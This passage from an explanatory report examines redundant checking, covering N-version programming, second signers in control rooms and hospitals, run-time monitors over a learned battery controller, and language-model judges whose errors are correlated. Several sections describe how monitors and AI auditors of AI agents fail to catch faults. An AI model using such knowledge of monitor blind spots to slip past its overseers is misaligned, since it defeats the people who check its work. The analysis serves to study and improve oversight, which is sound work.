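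Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson put the excess at 100 standard deviations and rejected independence.

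A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. Despite the complete overlap, the correlation (ρ) between their failures is only 0.59, because unequal failure rates keep the coefficient below 1. A company that calculates ρ for its own checkers should therefore also look at the conditional miss probability.

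Many of the common mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested.

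Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others, and that redundant versions might still be worth having. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what the study had done. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the teams' development environments would do little to prevent their versions from failing together.

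In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification. The 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider set of tasks and found that voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

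### Why separate checkers miss the same hard cases

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a theory in 1985 that accounts for such results without any contact between the teams. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a checker picked at random misses a particular fault, so that θ is high for hard faults and low for easy ones. If two checkers work entirely separately, they both miss that fault with probability θ². Over all faults, the chance of a joint miss is the average of θ², and that equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ:

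P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

Unless every fault is equally hard to catch, two separate checkers will both miss the same fault more often than multiplying their average miss rates would suggest.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 faulty recommendations are easy to catch, with a miss probability of 5 per cent, and that 10 are hard, with a miss probability of 55 per cent. One checker misses an average of 4.5 easy faults and 5.5 hard ones, for a total of 10 as before. Two checkers working separately let through an average of 3.25 faults, about three times as many as if their misses were independent, and nearly all of those are hard. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25, even without any contact between them, because both tend to miss the same hard faults.

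A third separate checker would reduce the 3.25 to about 1.7, so extra people help here, whereas they barely helped when everyone relied on the stale database. A company can't tell from two checkers' records which situation it is in. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit the point to Taiko Toeda's replication of their study, give a case in which a shared-cause model and a difficulty model make the same predictions for one and two reviewers. With nine reviewers, the shared-cause model predicts that 4.64 per cent of faults escape everyone, and the difficulty model predicts 0.94 per cent.

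Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods and so may find different cases hard. Two such teams can miss fewer faults together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose the operator has the miss probabilities above, but the engineer, using a different method, misses 1 per cent of the faults she finds hard and 11 per cent of the rest. He still misses 10 per cent on average, yet only about 0.55 faults get past both. A company should therefore choose a second checker for how well he catches the faults the first is likely to miss, even if another candidate has a slightly better overall record.

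### Three kinds of independence

Organisational independence means the people who want the approval do not manage, pay or reward the checker. It mainly affects whether he refuses once he has seen a fault. Technical independence means he does not rely on the same software, model, method or assumptions as what he checks. Independence of evidence means he has information from at least one source other than the system or person he is checking.

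The reliability engineer in the outage example has little organisational independence, since he works for the same company as the operator. But he recalculates the load himself, which gives him some technical independence, and the maintenance log gives him independent evidence. An outside consultant who ran her own software on the control room's database would have more organisational and technical independence, but she would still approve the outage, because the 400 MW limit appears only in the log.

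Ghanem and Al-Bander use a similar division to grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. Principal independence, which concerns who controls the auditor, is close to organisational independence. A review by the agent or its own operators scores 0, and a review by an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3. Substrate independence is technical independence applied to AI components such as the model family, tools and hosting. An auditor running the same model and tools as the agent scores 0, and one running a different vendor's model with a separate toolchain scores 2.

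Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence axis is narrower than independence of evidence as defined above, because it grades records only on who could have altered or fabricated them without detection. An agent's own account of its work scores 0, and a record from a protected computing environment, which lets an outsider verify what code ran, scores 3. An authentic record can still be wrong, as when a database with the best possible protection lists the damaged line at 500 MW. Elsewhere in their scheme, they partly address this gap by marking down an auditor who reads through the same data connection as the system. They also want every important record to state what it covers.

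An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any axis, on the assumption that an adversary will attack the weakest point. This rule can undervalue a good internal checker. The reliability engineer could not score above 1 overall because he belongs to the same organisation, even though he finds the fault. In the paper's own calculations, an internal team with different technology and well-protected records surfaces and reports at least 51.6 per cent of the faults the agent missed, whichever type of fault an adversary chooses, compared with 8.9 per cent for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family.

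Those percentages follow from the paper's stated assumptions. It assumes, for instance, that 90 per cent of the misses by an auditor on the same model family are common-cause misses, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds. Together, these two assumptions yield the headline figure that a conventional internal audit surfaces 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. Plausible alternative assumptions give figures between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent.

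One input comes from a measurement in a separate study, where nine AI judges from seven model families together carried about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. But those judges were scoring text, so using the figure here assumes that auditors would behave similarly. Nobody has yet measured β for AI auditors. The ranking of technology above organisation is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, and a company shouldn't use the percentages to decide how many checkers it needs.

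### How redundancy can lower safety

All the calculations so far hold the checkers' behaviour fixed. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this is a mistake in a 2004 article on whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire. Every extra guard is a potential insider who could help an attacker, which can create a new common cause of failure. People may work less hard when they know that others are doing the same job. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

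Once an engineer checks every outage, planners may start to propose tighter ones that load the last line in service to 99 per cent of its limit instead of 96. Suppose 100 requests are faulty, each checker misses 10 per cent of them, and the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second signature then cuts the faults that get through from 10 to 5.5. The planners would cancel that gain if they raised the number of faulty requests to about 182.

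Reduced effort can also cancel the benefit of a second check. Two independent checkers let through as many faults as a single checker who misses 10 per cent if each of them misses about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. That is a large drop in care, but a smaller one is enough if their misses are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, each checker's miss probability only has to rise to 17 per cent, and at 0.9 to 11 per cent.

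*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, recounts a calculation by Sagan. If each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15 per cent, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but a larger crew eventually becomes less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for such a loss of individual reliability in a simulated control room.

The economist Lian Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) models a team of checkers who weigh effort against punishment. All of them suffer the same penalty if a fault gets past the whole team, and none do if anyone catches it. Each new member makes it less likely that everyone will miss a fault, so each person has less reason to be careful and misses more. Whether the team improves depends on how quickly the effort of being slightly more careful falls as people relax. In the borderline case, halving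 one's miss probability always takes the same effort. Someone who would miss 10 per cent of faults alone would then miss about 32 per cent when paired with a similar colleague, so the pair would still miss 10 per cent and the second signature would add nothing.

Cheng's model leaves out that real engineers also care about their work and their reputation. Its result depends on penalizing signers only when all of them miss an error, and a company can change that rule. If someone reviews each signer's own misses, including those the other signer caught, a colleague's diligence no longer protects a careless signer, which in the model removes the reason to check less carefully.

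## What experiments show about people as second checkers

Lian Cheng's model predicts that signers make less effort when only their joint result counts. Psychologists have looked for the same effect in people who watch simulated cockpits, chemical plants and X-ray images. They have often found it, but its size depends heavily on whether the second person has seen the first person's answer and whether anyone will tell the second person how he did.

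### Two people in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a first experiment with 80 students who worked alone. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The aid did not announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

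These misses are omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid has not reported it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

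The next experiment tested whether a second person would help. Skitka divided 144 students into 48 pairs and 48 individuals, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot watched the same displays and worked on multiplication problems. Some participants learned in training that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

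On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect on either number. Only the explanation of the two errors reduced commission errors, to an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. It did not significantly reduce omission errors.

If one person misses 1.85 of six events on average, two people who miss events independently would both miss about 0.6. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gain that large, but it could easily have overlooked a gain of half an event. The result is therefore good evidence that the two crew members' misses were not independent, but weak evidence that the second person added nothing.

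NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, who made the same kinds of error in two-person crews. The experiment had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot contributed. Neither experiment required a second signature. The co-pilot could speak up, but the pilot could press a button without the co-pilot's approval.

### Less checking with a partner

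Skitka counted errors, which don't show whether each person in a pair had become less careful. Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly in a simulated control room. Their 36 participants, nearly all of them students, ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two raw readings. Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same chambers and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result.

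Over 144 trials, people working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 84.56, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.03). This is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. In pairs, at least one partner checked the diagnosis in an average of 125.00 trials, but this advantage over people working alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

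A p-value of 0.18 means that, if pairs and individuals covered the same number of trials on average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 18 of 100 such experiments. It doesn't mean that the gain is zero. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 fewer trials covered by pairs than by individuals to 31 more. People working alone left only 32 trials unchecked, so the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to almost complete coverage. The uncertainty is probably even greater, because the test's degrees of freedom suggest that it counted each pair's score twice.

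By Cymek and colleagues' best estimate, pairs achieved roughly half the possible benefit of adding a second person. Two people who were as careful as the solo participants, and whose lapses were independent, would have covered about 137 trials, a gain of 25. The pairs gained about 13. This is less pessimistic than the researchers' conclusion that social loafing can cancel the whole benefit.

More worryingly, the pairs' lead nearly disappeared over time. Pairs were clearly ahead in the first two four-minute blocks, but then solo participants checked more and people with partners checked slightly less. The session lasted 48 minutes, far less than a control-room shift. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people looked but not how many faults they would have caught.

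An earlier experiment did include automation failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), found that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller when people expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and give them the results afterwards.

### Feedback, accountability and pay

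Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested the effect of individual feedback in two further experiments. Participants monitored an automated process alone or in pairs, and some of those in pairs expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one.

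Two people can still find more failures than one, even if social loafing cuts each person's detection rate by 25 per cent. Suppose someone working alone would find 70 per cent of failures. With a partner, each would find 52.5 per cent, but together they would find about 77 per cent if their misses were independent. The benefit disappears only if one person alone would find about 89 per cent or more, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. Social loafing therefore does the most damage when the first reviewer is already good, as companies would hope their operators are.

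These experiments support the rule change that Cheng's model suggests, which is to review each signer's own misses. The company could do this by planting faults and telling each signer which ones they missed. Participants in the experiments expected feedback only once, at the end of a session, so it is unclear how long the effect would last in a job.

Telling people in general terms that they are accountable may do less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did check the automation more, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. A clause in a procedure can make the engineer answerable for his signature without making him feel accountable for it.

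In a much larger experiment, offering people a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect on their accuracy or on how many errors they caught. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They offered half of the participants £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate tenth.

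The result does not contradict the feedback experiments. Each of Beck and colleagues' participants worked alone, without a partner to encourage loafing, so there may have been little lost effort for a bonus to restore. The bonus was also small, and most participants could expect not to win it. The difficulty of the errors seems to have mattered more. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus will not give an engineer missing knowledge, such as how a damaged joint affects a line's limit.

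Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in rejecting a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to accept more wrong figures but also to reject fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy changed little. An engineer giving a second signature might likewise approve more wrong decisions if the form requires one click to approve but three paragraphs to refuse. The company still needs his reasons for refusing, but it can also ask for reasons when he approves.

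People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who viewed it favourably, but they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured this attitude in a survey a week earlier and did not assign it at random, so making an enthusiastic engineer more sceptical would not necessarily make him better at checking.

### Seeing the first answer

In a blind check, the second person doesn't see the first person's conclusion before making his own. If he has seen it, or the first person has told him anything else that may sway him, the check is primed. In the line-outage example, the engineer's check is blind if he calculates the load before anyone shows him the operator's figure of 96 per cent.

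*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks, either alone or in pairs in which one person checked after the other. Neither person in a pair reduced their effort when the second could not see the first's results. But when the second could see them and the first had made almost no mistakes, the second checked much less and missed more defects than someone working alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

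In her 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. In the blind version, people working alone found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session. Pairs found 6.38, or 71 per cent, more than the roughly 64 per cent expected if two people performed like the solo participants and their misses were independent. No one appeared to loaf, but pairs raised more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 compared with 1.6.

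In the other version, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. The marks actually came from a script that marked every target in the first three quarters of the session and none of the nine in the last quarter. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of those nine, about the same as people working alone (3.21). They spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew someone would see their work.

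Blinding therefore made little difference in this task. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may explain why people loafed in the 2022 experiment, but the two studies also differed in other ways, and she calls for a direct test. Her figure for pairs in the unblinded version, 6.06 of the nine targets, combines the targets found by real first inspectors with those found by second inspectors who saw no marks in that part of the session. We can't infer from it how the second inspectors would have searched if they had seen a real partner's incomplete marks.

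The first checker's reliability also seems to matter. Cymek describes an experiment by other researchers in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had done so. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable, but not when the first checker had been less reliable. An engineer who has seen a hundred sound requests from the same operator is in the same position as the people who followed a highly reliable checker.

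People may also relax after a machine has done the first check. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for most of the session, but then it missed five defects. Students who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

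Both groups had uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and reported high effort. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked in the right places but paid less attention. This makes second signatures harder to audit, because a log can show that the engineer opened the maintenance record but not that he took in the 400 MW limit. Requiring him to enter the limit he found on a form would provide better evidence.

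Blinding can't help if both signers rely on the same outdated database. None of these experiments tested that case, because every participant could see the evidence needed to find the fault.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have required second signatures for decades, usually from a second nurse before a patient receives certain medicines. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, and reported the results in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses independently checked only 36 of them (1.0 per cent). Another 92.5 per cent received a primed check, and the rest received an incomplete check or none.

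For doses with a mandatory double-check, the researchers found no significant association between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check (odds ratio 0.89), but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the true effect could be a useful reduction in errors or a modest increase. Since almost all the checks were primed, the study provides almost no evidence about independent checks.

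The results were better where a double-check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may check more attentively when they have decided that a dose needs it. But they may also have chosen to check when they had more time, which could itself explain the difference. Because the study was observational, it cannot separate these explanations.

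Nurses' double-checks of medication took an average of 6.4 minutes each, which helps explain why independent ones are rare. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse hinder double-checking. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An engineer giving the second signature would face the same problem if the operator had trained him.

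Some nurses also regard the second check as pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign, and calls the process "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but control-room operators who reasoned the same way could keep using a line limit after an inspector had lowered it.

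Second checkers can miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. In simulated emergencies with child patients, *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could have intercepted, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise that it was wrong. Emergencies are an unusually hard test, and nurses with more time might do better.

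*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) reviewed 13 studies. Three were of high quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors with double-checking. Most of the comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent. The review concludes that the evidence is insufficient to show that two checkers are better than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replies in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that this demonstrates a lack of good research and is no reason to stop using independent checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible, but a hospital that relies on the Institute's argument has to make its checks independent first.

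There is some evidence that a second check reduces errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking. The rate was 29 per cent lower with double-checking, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

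There is even less evidence from industry. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan (2023) reviewed studies from high-consequence industries outside healthcare and found only a few, none of which showed that two people detect more errors than one. *Check Mate*, a paper by the safety consultants Watson and Sides, similarly observes that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite the lack of evidence.

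### Working conditions for a second signer

A grid company could apply these findings to the Wednesday outage without much new equipment. The engineer would receive the request without the operator's result, take the limits from the maintenance log and enter his own figure before the screen showed hers. He would have no other task during that time. Every few weeks the company would plant a faulty request and tell each signer individually whether they had caught it. The evidence for these measures varies, and much of it comes from students in sessions of about an hour.

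| Working condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Each signer expects feedback on their own catches and misses | Manzey and colleagues; *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | Fairly strong in the laboratory, where related experiments agree; unproven over months of real work |
| The second signer reaches an answer before seeing the first | The 2022 and 2024 experiments that Cymek reports | Moderate; seeing a reliable partner's results did clear harm in one task and little in another |
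| The second signer has no competing task | The contrast between the same experiments | Weak, because they differed in other ways too |
| Signers learn about omission and commission errors | Skitka | Limited; one experiment, with fewer commission errors but no clear change in omissions |
| Refusing takes no more work than approving | Beck and colleagues | Strong for people who check alone, but easier refusal also stops more sound proposals |
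| The company reserves second checks for decisions that seem to need them | Westbrook and colleagues' results for optional checks | Weak, because the nurses chose which doses to check |

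## Software as the second checker

A power-flow program runs the same calculation on the thousandth outage request as on the first, and a colleague's earlier approval doesn't affect the result. Given the experiments on people, these properties make software look attractive as a second checker. But if a program shares a database, a wrong assumption or training data with whatever it checks, it will make the same mistake on every request.

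A rule-based checker tests a proposed action against stated rules, such as "no line may exceed its limit after any single failure". A learned checker, such as a language model judging another model's output, gets its standard from training data and a written prompt instead of an explicit specification, so nobody can predict exactly which proposals it will reject.

### A power-flow check, step by step

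For the Wednesday outage, the program starts from a model of the grid. The model lists which points each line connects, the line's limit and its reactance, which is a measure of how strongly it resists alternating current. The program removes the line that needs insulators and calculates the flow on the others. In the simplest version, known as the DC approximation, the flow depends on the voltage angles δ₁ and δ₂ at the two ends of the line and on its reactance x:

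flow = (δ₁ − δ₂) / x

The two remaining lines are identical and connect the same two points, so each carries half of the 480 MW.

Next the program simulates further failures, one at a time. If a line fails, its flow moves to the lines that are left:

new flow on a line = old flow + d × old flow on the failed line

Here d is the share of the lost flow that the line picks up. With only one path left, d is 1 and the new flow is 240 + 240 = 480 MW. In a grid with many paths, the lost flow would spread across them and d would usually be less than 1.

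Finally, the program compares each result with the line's limit. It passes the outage if the limit in its data is 500 MW and blocks it if the limit is 400 MW. If it blocks the outage, it can also report which line would overload, after which failure and by how much, and the engineer can confirm this by hand.

A check like this catches every breach of a stated limit in the cases it simulates, including any that a busy operator forgot. It misses wrong limits, failures that nobody listed, such as a storm bringing down two lines on the same towers, and effects that its equations leave out. For example, the DC approximation ignores changes in voltage level, so engineers need a fuller calculation to find a voltage collapse.

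### Run-time monitors

When software acts without waiting for approval, a rule-based check has to work while the system is running. A run-time monitor measures the system's state and intervenes before the system leaves its safe range. In a common design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a simple fallback controller takes over when the monitor's safety condition is no longer met. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between the two controllers.

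Suppose a learned controller charges and discharges a large battery to keep the damaged line below 400 MW. The monitor reads the flow once a minute. Whatever the learned controller does, the flow can rise by at most 20 MW in a minute, and the fallback needs up to a minute to stop the rise. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at any reading above 360 MW. If the reading is exactly 360 MW, the learned controller stays in control and the flow could be 380 MW a minute later. The monitor then switches, and the flow could reach 400 MW before the fallback stops the rise. With a threshold of 380 MW, the flow could reach 420 MW.

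The main advantage of this design is that the calculation holds however the learned controller works. But the 20 MW figure, the meter reading and the limit all have to be correct. If the monitor used the outdated limit of 500 MW, its threshold would be 460 MW and the damaged line could run well over its real limit. A very cautious threshold also causes problems, because the fallback would often replace a better controller unnecessarily.

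The design also needs a fallback that is safe and good enough to use. This is easy for a planned outage, because the company can leave the line in service. It is harder for a service that people need every minute, as the UK's air traffic failure showed.

### What a learned checker can add

An inspector might have written "joint running hot, keep under 400 until replaced" in a free-text field of the maintenance log. A rule that compares numeric fields would skip this note, but a language model could read it, connect it to the right line and object to the outage. Learned checkers are most useful for information like this, which nobody has turned into rules.

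However, the company has no guarantee that the model will object. It can only estimate how likely the model is to miss a fault by testing it on known faults, and the result can depend on details that should be irrelevant. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models compared pairs of answers, and swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4 per cent of cases. Random choices would reverse about half the time, so position must have influenced many of the verdicts. Newer models may do better than these fairly old ones, but a power-flow program gives the same result regardless of the order in which it reads the lines.

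Even the model that wrote a proposal can help check it. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the checker can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ, concentrate on one claim at a time, or look up a source that the earlier attempts left out. But a blind spot can persist if no one examines the false claim or if the available evidence can't settle it.

### How much language models share their errors

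A learned checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. One set of data covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

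A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers would raise an alarm if the two answers were wrong in different ways, but not if they were wrong in the same way. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Their 60 per cent figure is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so it is not the correlation ρ in the formula for joint misses.

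Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each answer 90 per cent of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 per cent of them. If they agree on 87 per cent, their similarity is about 0.31. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

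Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 others, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. But after controlling for accuracy, they still found a correlation for every judge, between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. They also report that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

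The estimate that nine AI judges are worth about two independent ones, which Ghanem and Al-Bander used in their calculations about auditors, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is:

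effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. More judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the number cannot exceed about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if the judges were independent. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong. Taking a majority vote was no better than using the best single judge. That result does not apply to a second signature, because one refusal is enough to stop the action. But the unanimous mistakes would still get through, since no judge would have refused. Some of these mistakes may come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree, but separating items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall relative to independent judges.

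More recent models are more accurate but share more of the errors they still make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each of two such judges misses 8 faulty recommendations in 100, the formula for joint misses predicts that about 4.8 will get past both, compared with 0.6 if their errors were independent. The second judge would catch about 40 per cent of what the first missed, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

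Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors. The average correlation between the errors of a frontier judge (one of the most capable commercial models) and those of a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. On the same assumptions, pairing a frontier judge with a small judge that errs in 34 per cent of cases would leave about 3.6 faults, fewer than pairing it with a second frontier judge. But if the small judge errs as often on sound proposals as on faulty ones, it would also reject about a third of the sound ones. A grid company would soon stop using a checker that held up a third of its sound maintenance jobs.

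A different design does not guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0 per cent of the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of this agreement may come from the labels, because the human raters could have followed conventions missing from the instructions.

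### Does another provider's model help?

Several studies find that a model checks another model's answers better than its own. *PROVE* (2026) tested a method for finding wrong answers to questions about medical images. When a different model did the checking, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent when models checked their own answers. The comparison somewhat favours the outside checker, which was always GPT-5.4, the best checker in the study. But every model, including GPT-5.4, was worst at checking its own answers, which suggests that a model tends to miss the same errors when checking as when answering.

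*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that reviewing models found. Two sessions of the same model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. The study treats this as descriptive support for the idea that different models miss different errors, because overlap can also be lower when one model finds fewer errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed its best member, but it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Awuni and colleagues report that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

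Other results are less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so changing provider made no visible difference. After controlling for the models' accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the two question sets. When *RubricRefine* (2026) used a Claude model instead of GPT-4.1 to check GPT-4.1's work, the success rate rose from 85.2 to 86.1 per cent. It ran only three trials with Claude, so the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a five-point gain.

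The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they start from different comparisons. If a model has been checking its own work, replacing it as the checker usually helps. If the checker is already another model from the same family, replacing it with an equally strong model from another company helps less, or not at all. The studies also define a family differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts the raw version of a Llama model and the version trained to follow instructions as two families, although the second is built from the first. A company that buys its checker from another provider can reasonably expect some benefit, but it should measure how many of the first model's misses the second one catches before relying on it. All of these studies used question answering or similar tasks, so the correlations they found may not hold for outage requests.

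### A backup that stopped on the same flight plan

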